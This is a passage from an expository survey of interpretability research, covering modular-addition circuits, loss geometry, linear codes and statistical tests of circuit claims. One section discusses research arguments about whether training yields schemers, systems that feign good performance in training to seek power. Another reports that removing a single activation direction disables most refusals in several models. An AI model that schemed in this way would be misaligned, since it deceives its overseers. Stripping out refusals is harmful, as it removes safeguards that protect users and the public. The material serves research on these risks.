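They then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two coordinates explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their evidence concerns an early stage of the computation, whereas Zhong and colleagues relied on logits and gradients. Two networks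 with the same early representation can still produce different logits if they process it differently afterwards.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for agreement at a more abstract level. They compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar with circles. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and combining the circles leaves only one number.

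A network that adds modulo 59 might use a circle on which consecutive numbers are neighbours. The correct answer then scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994. On a second circle, where consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, the same two numbers score 1 and −0.237. The totals are 2 and 0.757, so the network can separate them easily. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for good separation, and they found roughly this logarithmic growth in transformers and in simpler networks with trainable embeddings. Networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes instead use every available circle.

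This account covers a wide range of networks partly because it leaves out how they combine the points on each circle. Predicting which additions a damaged network is most likely to get wrong still requires that detail, because a pizza network with only one circle fails on opposite numbers and a clock network does not.

Even with the algorithm fixed, the training procedure affects how a network implements it. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied networks that grok, meaning that they fit the training data long before they suddenly begin to generalise. They measured how many neurons a layer effectively uses by

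$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Two neurons with equal weights count as 2, and two with weights of 3 and 1 count as 1.6. With Adam, a common optimiser, networks that learned addition modulo 31 used about 154 of the 256 neurons in their first hidden layer. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

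Sager and colleagues found the same circle-based computation under every learning rule that led to grokking, and no sign of the pizza algorithm. The two numbers enter their networks through separate weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found four coordinates instead of a disc in networks with this arrangement, so the findings may be compatible. But anyone who had studied only networks trained with Adam might have expected modular addition to leave about a third of the neurons nearly unused, which was not true of the networks with equalised gradients.

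The circles a network uses depend on its random starting point. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this as a lottery within each neuron, in which the initial weights determine which frequency wins. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself does not always settle on a single frequency. A prior that assumes one frequency per neuron should therefore be limited to certain networks and training conditions.

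### The geometry of the loss

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a more general way to compare mechanisms with the same outputs. It measures how far the weights can move from a solution before the loss rises noticeably.

If a network computes f(x) = ab²x, where a and b are its weights, and the correct output is always 0, then the settings a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 both give the correct output for every x. If x² is 1 on average, the mean squared error is a²b⁴. Near the first setting, this is about b⁴, so the error stays within 0.0001 as long as b is between −0.1 and 0.1. Near the second, it is about a², so a must be between −0.01 and 0.01. The range for b is ten times as wide as the range for a, and it is a hundred times as wide if the limit on the error is 0.00000001.

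In general, the volume of weights around a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The learning coefficient λ is 1/4 for the first setting and 1/2 for the second. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner weighs a solution with average loss L approximately by

$$e^{-(nL+\lambda\log n)}$$

When two solutions have the same loss, only λ matters, and the learner increasingly prefers the one with more room (lower λ) as n grows. This prior can distinguish settings of the weights that compute the same function, which the results on functions could not do. When the losses differ, the preference may change with more data. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B's but a λ 5 higher. The formula favours B with 1,000 examples and A with 10,000.

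In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating λ for a trained network by sampling weights near the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. The same year, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied a tiny network that represents features as the corners of polygons. During training, it moved from arrangements with higher loss and lower λ to ones with lower loss and higher λ. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate in a small two-layer language model. Changes in the estimate marked stages in which the model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and later formed the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence.

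These measurements connect the geometry of the loss to internal structure. But in both studies the loss fell as one structure replaced another, so the studies don't test whether λ predicts which of two equally accurate mechanisms a network will have. Watanabe's formula also describes a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, whereas gradient descent may stay near a solution with little room around it if it arrives there first. Very different mechanisms can have the same λ, so even exact values would only rank candidate mechanisms.

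### When training produces linear codes

A theory of training could also justify a constraint on the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps gave more sensible results than flexible ones but could not explain why. If training reliably produced linear codes, that would be a reason to use linear maps.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study this question using objects that have a shape and a colour. A network represents shape linearly if the step from a circle to a square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. They call the cosine similarity between these two steps "abstraction" (α). It is 1 if the steps are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

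For a linear network with two layers, they derive the value of α at the end of training:

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs vary with the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. If the network has to output shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, whatever the value of ν_x. If both ratios are 0.5, α is 1/3.

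The difference affects how well a probe generalises. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for shape on red objects and applies it to blue ones. With moderate noise, its error rate might be 2% when α is 1 but about 25% when α is 1/3.

Yang and colleagues observed that an image network's α rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1, whereas earlier theories predicted perfectly parallel steps at the end of training. Their exact solution assumes that the last layer is always optimal for the current representation and that the data are symmetric between the values of each concept. They extended parts of the theory to very wide nonlinear networks, in which ReLU makes α depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. They also proved that the steps are less parallel after the nonlinearity than just before it, and found evidence of this in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model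 Gemma 4.

Knowledge of training supports a linear constraint for only some concepts. The constraint is best justified when the training targets treat a concept the same way in every context. The next word in a text often depends on combinations of concepts, so a language model may have a less consistent direction for a concept than a classifier trained to report it. It may also be better to look for linear codes before a nonlinearity than after it.

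In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect results like these to grow into a "learning mechanics" that supports interpretability much as physics supports biology. They expect this theory to predict mainly coarse averages. If so, it would be more useful for justifying a general constraint, such as linearity, than for identifying a particular circuit.

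### Counting hidden goals

Some researchers have estimated whether an AI system will have a hidden goal from the number of possible outcomes of training. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered schemers, which are systems that perform well in training in order to gain power for some other purpose. He argued that a system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to perform well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since most such goals give it a reason to perform well in training. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance, which suggests that training will produce a schemer, other things being equal.

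Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument, which says that if training could produce a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is reason to think training avoids it. He estimated a probability of about 25% that training a system to pursue goals with standard methods would produce a schemer, if the system is capable of scheming.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. The experiment on even and odd digits illustrates their point. Of the 2^100 ways to label the test images, more than half get between 47 and 53 wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. Yet the trained networks made fewer than two errors on average. Counting each function equally predicts this result badly because training doesn't choose among functions with equal probability.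 Belrose and Pope also object to the assumption that a goal is a separate part of a system and that training fills it in from a list.

Hubinger, who had made a similar argument about deceptive AI systems, replied that one should count programs or settings of the weights rather than functions. Simple functions then count for more, which answers the objection that counting predicts networks will fail to generalise. But the conclusion about schemers now depends on how complex schemers are.

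Suppose that one 20-bit goal leads to honest good performance and 2^30, or about a billion, goals lead to scheming. The odds of a schemer depend on the measure:

| Measure | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Every goal counts equally | About a billion to 1 |
| Each goal has weight 2^(−K), and schemers' goals take 40 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| Each goal has weight 2^(−K), and schemers' goals take 60 bits | 1 to 1,024 |
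| Schemers and non-schemers count equally as groups | 1 to 1 |

If goals are weighted by complexity, having many possible goals matters only if their descriptions are short enough, and neither side knows how long they are. Carlsmith noted that schemers might have an advantage because training could select the simplest of their many possible goals, and a disadvantage because they need extra reasoning to work out that they should perform well. The total also depends on what counts as a separate goal, as with the mouse that may want cheese or any food.

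The experiments on simplicity bias support weighting by complexity, but only for functions that networks learn in ordinary classification tasks. Mingard and colleagues used test images of the same kind as the training images, whereas a schemer and an honest system would differ mainly in situations unlike training. Li and colleagues' experiment with parentheses is more relevant to schemers because it showed which rules training produced when two rules fitted the data equally well. This kind of experiment counts how often training produces each rule, so researchers don't have to choose a measure over possible goals. But to count schemers, researchers would first need a way to recognise them, and good behaviour in training doesn't distinguish them from honest systems.

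## Testing a single claim about a mechanism

A researcher who cannot rank every possible explanation of a network may still be able to settle one statement about it, such as "some pair of attention heads carries the answer". She needs evidence against the mechanisms that would make the statement false, but she doesn't need to distinguish among those that would make it true. He et al. worked out how much evidence such a test takes and when no amount is enough.

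### The price of a claim

Suppose the claim is that exchanging the outputs of two particular heads between inputs makes a language model give the donor's answer more than 90% of the time. A network falsifies the claim if its success rate is 90% or less. If the true rate is 95%, the falsifying network that is hardest to rule out has a rate of exactly 90%. The average evidence that one trial gives against it is the KL divergence between the two rates:

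$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}+0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.017$$

The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. He and colleagues use the term "information distance" for this quantity and write it D\*. When the experimenter can choose between several kinds of trial, the general definition is

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\in\mathcal H_c}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

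Here θ is the true mechanism, 𝓗_c is the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false, P^a is the distribution of outcomes in trials of kind a, and w_a is the share of trials of that kind. D\* is the evidence per trial against the mechanism in 𝓗_c that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides her trials among the kinds to make that evidence as large as possible.

Let α be the largest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. He and colleagues prove that a test with this error rate, if it is sure to assert the true claim eventually, needs on average at least

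$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For α = 0.05 the evidence has to reach 20 to 1, or about 3 nats. If each trial contributes 0.01 nats, that takes about 300 trials. For the two heads, the minimum depends on how far the true success rate is above the threshold:

| True success rate | D\* (nats per trial) | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
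| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,229 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 538,000 |

### A test that can stop at any time

To carry out the test, the researcher computes a ratio after each trial:

$$E_t=\frac{R_t}{\sup_{\theta'\in\mathcal H_c}L_t(\theta')}$$

L_t(θ′) is the probability of the results so far under the mechanism θ′, so the denominator is the highest probability that any mechanism falsifying the claim gives those results. R_t is the average probability of the same results under a mixture of mechanisms that she fixed in advance. She asserts the claim as soon as E_t reaches 1/α.

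For the two heads, she might give equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 1. After n successes in a row, R_t is 1/(n + 1) and the best falsifying network gives the results a probability of 0.9ⁿ. The ratio first passes 20 after 69 successes. If she put all the weight on a rate of 100%, 29 successes would be enough, but a single failure before then would permanently reduce R_t to zero, and she could never assert the claim.

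The error rate is at most 5% whichever mixture the researcher picks. Suppose the claim is false and θ′ is the true mechanism. The ratio R_t/L_t(θ′) starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 with every trial. Because the ratio is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the experiment runs. E_t is never larger than this ratio, because its denominator uses the best-fitting falsifying mechanism, so the same limit applies to E_t. The researcher can therefore look at the results after every trial and stop when she likes without raising the error rate above 5%.

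He and colleagues also prove that the average number of trials approaches the lower bound as α approaches zero, even if the researcher has to learn how best to divide the trials while running them. At α = 0.05, their tests of circuit claims took 3.5 to 19 times as many trials as the lower bound.

### Claims that an experiment cannot settle

D\* is zero when some mechanism that would falsify the claim produces the same data as the true mechanism. For a researcher who sees only a network's answers to parity questions, the claim "this network is not a counter" has a D\* of zero, because a counter could give the same answers.

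Another example is the recurrent network and the chain that He and colleagues built from noisy units, which have identical outputs. They differ in integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. It measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would be lost under the least damaging cut. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. A researcher who only sets inputs and reads outputs at the chosen moment has at most a 5% chance, with any valid test, of concluding that the recurrent network is integrated, even though it is. Recording interior units makes D\* positive.

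Partial recordings can leave a network's mechanism undetermined. He and colleagues describe parity networks in which two units are hidden from the experimenter. Each unit has a fidelity, which is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it never makes a mistake. Everything the experimenter can record depends on the two hidden fidelities only through their product, so 0.40 and 0.80 give the same data as 0.50 and 0.64. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by intervening to set one hidden unit, but not by recording for longer.

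### Why a wide margin can be expensive

A claim that holds by a wide margin can still be hard to establish, as with claims about integrated information. This quantity is the total loss from the cut that has the smallest loss per severed connection. In one of He and colleagues' networks, a cut through three connections loses 0.267 bits and a cut through ten loses 0.889, so both lose 0.089 bits per connection. A minute change in one unit's reliability determines which cut meets the definition, and so whether the network has 0.267 or 0.889 bits of integrated information.

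On the high side of this cliff, the claim that integrated information exceeds half a bit holds with 0.389 bits to spare. But networks for which the claim is false are almost identical to the true one, so the experimenter needs many trials to tell them apart. If h is the distance to the cliff on a logarithmic scale of reliability, D\* is about 0.594h². The minimum is about 50,000 trials at a distance of 0.01 and about 200,000 at 0.005, while the margin hardly changes. Among 6,000 networks for which the claim held by at least 0.13 bits, the number of trials needed at the 99th percentile was 880 times the median.

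Circuit size can also jump abruptly, because it is the size of the smallest set of components that passes a threshold. He and colleagues measured it for indirect object identification in the original GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six models solved the task at least 98.9% of the time. The last column gives the median number of interventions needed to establish the circuit size at the 90% threshold as an upper limit.

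| Model | Best pair of heads | Best set of three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

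Establishing that two heads are enough took over a hundred times as much effort for seed 343 as for seed 21, because seed 343's best pair only just passes the threshold. The threshold also affects how the models compare, since the five seeds have circuits of equal size at 90% but not at 95%.

Researchers more often estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and judge the claim from those estimates. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. When the threshold was half a percentage point above the true rate of the best set, this procedure wrongly reported a sufficient set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The test by He and colleagues made no such error in 3,600 audits of the six models.

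### Some circuit and no smaller circuit

The claim that at most k heads are enough is existential, so one sufficient set, which He and colleagues call a witness, makes it true. Their test for such claims averages the evidence over all candidate sets. With 1,000 candidates, a witness has to reach 20,000 to 1 by itself to bring the average to 20. This requires 9.9 nats of evidence instead of 3.0, and therefore about 3.3 times as many trials. Multiplying the evidence of all candidates would also be valid, but every insufficient set would then increase the number of interventions needed. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying took 5 to 143 times as many interventions as averaging.

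In larger models there are too many sets to list. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the search problem are NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. One such version is finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. The difficulty remains when the networks are shallow, and many versions are hard even to approximate.

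A more modest goal, finding a sufficient circuit that contains one neuron known to be indispensable to it, is tractable. For example, a researcher can delete neurons one by one until the behaviour breaks, then restore the last one deleted. The resulting circuit may still contain unnecessary neurons. These are worst-case results, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that useful heuristics may exist for some of the hard problems.

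The test by He and colleagues works with any search heuristic, provided that the evidence for a candidate comes only from trials run after the search proposed it. The researcher can give the jth proposal a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)), so that the weights never add up to more than 1. The fifth proposal then has a weight of 1/30 and needs evidence of 600 to 1, or 6.4 nats, however many sets the search could have proposed.

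To show that no smaller set is enough, the researcher has to rule out every one. Ruling out a single set takes few tests. A pair with a success rate of 90% would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so two failures are normally enough to dismiss it. She doesn't need to correct for the number of pairs, because she would wrongly accept the claim only if she dismissed a pair that really is sufficient, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs and about 6.3 million sets of three, so there are soon too many to test.

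### Audits of language models

He and colleagues then tested claims about seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the success rates in a pilot study. They recorded the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of trials before the first trial of the audit.

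They established 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and every set they certified also passed its threshold on new prompts. The check on new prompts is useful with so many claims because the 5% error limit applies to each claim separately. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. The ranges were meant to cover 80%, so they were, if anything, slightly too wide.

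In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower limits met and gave an exact circuit size. Three Qwen2.5 models named capitals almost without error, but at the 90% threshold the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three each. For the largest model, which did only indirect object identification, the audit put the number of heads between two and seven.

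Five of the models refused most harmful requests. For each, 120 to 200 trials were enough to establish that removing a single direction from the activations prevents refusals on more than 90% of such requests. In a further check on 572 harmful requests, removing the direction reduced refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

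He and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on one direction, but the claim they tested is narrower. It leaves open what that direction represents and whether removing some other direction would have the same effect. Exchanges call for the same caution, because a parasite feature would pass the test as readily as a genuine one, since exchanging it does change the output in the predicted way.

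### Choices that remain without a prior

The error rate holds for every falsifying mechanism, so the researcher doesn't need to say which mechanisms are probable. In this sense the guarantee needs no prior. The mixture in R_t and the weights on candidates look like priors, but a poor choice only makes a true claim more expensive to establish, or prevents the researcher from establishing it. She still makes several other choices:

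| Choice | Role |
|---|---|
| Components, such as attention heads | Defines the claim |
| Threshold, such as 90% | Defines the claim |
| Intervention, such as exchanging outputs at the last token | Defines the claim |
| Distribution of prompts | Defines the claim |
| Set of falsifying mechanisms | Constrains the hypotheses if it leaves out a mechanism that would make the claim false |

For the circuit claims, the last choice excludes almost nothing, because an exchange on randomly drawn prompts has some success rate whatever the network's mechanism, and the test covers every rate up to the threshold.

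He and colleagues' most efficient test of claims about integrated information constrains the hypotheses by assuming that the experimenter knows the wiring of a four-unit network and that each unit is equally reliable in every state. This leaves four unknown numbers. If reliability varied with the state, there would be 64, and the test's 5% guarantee would no longer apply. Testing one claim with the assumption took a median of 39,000 observed transitions between states, while an alternative test without it needed 7.5 million. Part of this difference came from a better statistic, since the alternative test took 4 to 13 times as many transitions even under the same assumption.

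In a related experiment, the recordings that gave the most precise estimates under an assumed model were also the worst for detecting that the model was wrong. A researcher who adds constraints to reduce the number of trials may need other trials to check those constraints.

A claim can also be untestable if the researcher excludes no alternatives. Suppose the claim is that a network computes parity on strings of every length. By Moore's theorem, some machine agrees with the network on every string up to the longest one tested but gets parity wrong on a longer one. If the falsifying set includes such machines, D\* is zero, so the researcher has to exclude them by assumption or limit the claim to certain lengths.

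Choices that only define the claim can become constraints when someone interprets the result. "Two heads are enough" is true or false whether or not heads are a natural unit of the computation. But calling these two heads the mechanism assumes that the mechanism consists of heads and that no redundant set does the same work.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar findings about neural networks, in which attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits have all given plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

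They propose to test each finding against an explicit null hypothesis. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many of them, b, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so if even one random network matches the trained one, the p-value exceeds the usual threshold of 0.05.

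Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes on the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Doing better than guessing therefore does not show that a probe has found something BERT learned in training, because a probe can also do so using random computation.

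The result depends on what the researcher randomises. A third experiment, on the geographical position of places, randomised only the later layers of a Pythia model and kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. These vectors alone contained some information about position. The final layers of the trained model did better than the randomised ones, so training the later layers contributed something. Randomising the token vectors as well would have tested whether training had contributed anything at all.

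Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar", since several incompatible explanations may all beat a random network. They attribute the deeper problem to questions the data cannot settle. For example, a researcher can measure how much disabling a component changes the output, and this effect has a single correct value. But it doesn't show that the mechanism is located in that component, because other components may be able to do the same job.

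They ask researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure errors. They also suggest putting a prior on explanations and reporting the whole posterior distribution. The posterior would stay spread out when the data cannot separate the explanations, and the prior alone would then determine how the probability is divided among them.

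Claudia Shi and colleagues had already applied hypothesis tests to circuits in 2024. According to He and colleagues, earlier statistical work of this kind measured the uncertainty in one circuit's score, while their own tests also cover claims about all circuits up to a certain size.

### Predictions for unseen inputs

All these guarantees apply only to prompts drawn from a chosen distribution. In the parentheses experiment by Li and colleagues, replacing the attention patterns with uniform attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across transformers, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who found that the patterns hardly matter on familiar strings would therefore have been wrong to assume the same for unfamiliar ones.

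Li and colleagues propose prediction on unseen inputs as a standalone test. A researcher studies a network's internals on familiar inputs, predicts its answers to a new kind of input, and checks the predictions. They did this with 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dogs that do wait did move", the two rules give different questions.

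Some of the transformers had a head that attended especially to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. These transformers were much more likely to apply the main-clause rule to unfamiliar sentences. Disabling the heads left this behaviour essentially unchanged, so they were apparently not a necessary part of the rule's mechanism.

Li and colleagues accept this because they judge an explanation by its predictions, not by whether it describes a real mechanism. Their method requires many comparable networks whose behaviour on the new inputs is known, and a researcher assessing one large model may not have them. A sign that works across a population can also fail in an individual case. In the parentheses experiment, about a quarter of the heads of one type changed what they attended to on unfamiliar strings.

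### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should also test their choice of components. Researchers usually begin with neurons, features, heads or circuits, and if the method gives promising results, they tend to assume that the network organises its computation at that level. Hu and colleagues want them to treat this as a hypothesis and check the neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to a variable should check whether the variable is still available from the rest of the population, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

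Their proposal is conceptual and draws on experience in neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that individually responded to them. A study limited to single neurons would have missed this. In some experiments on artificial networks, however, manipulating single interpretable units did change behaviour, so the neuron is sometimes a suitable unit of analysis.

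The corresponding step for He and colleagues' circuits would be to test claims about directions within the two heads, or about components other than heads. If a single direction carried the answer, the two-head claim would be true but less specific than it could be.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish a component's effect from its role. When researchers suddenly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds stop singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region they recover. Sudden silencing disrupts other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one, so its effect does not measure what the silenced region itself does. To identify a component's role, a researcher has to state what operation it performs and derive predictions that differ from those of a rival account.

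A 2016 study of mice by Nuo Li and colleagues tested how a whole system is organised. Before a planned movement, both hemispheres of a motor area show preparatory activity. Each hemisphere might maintain its own, both might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The results suggest two partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other.
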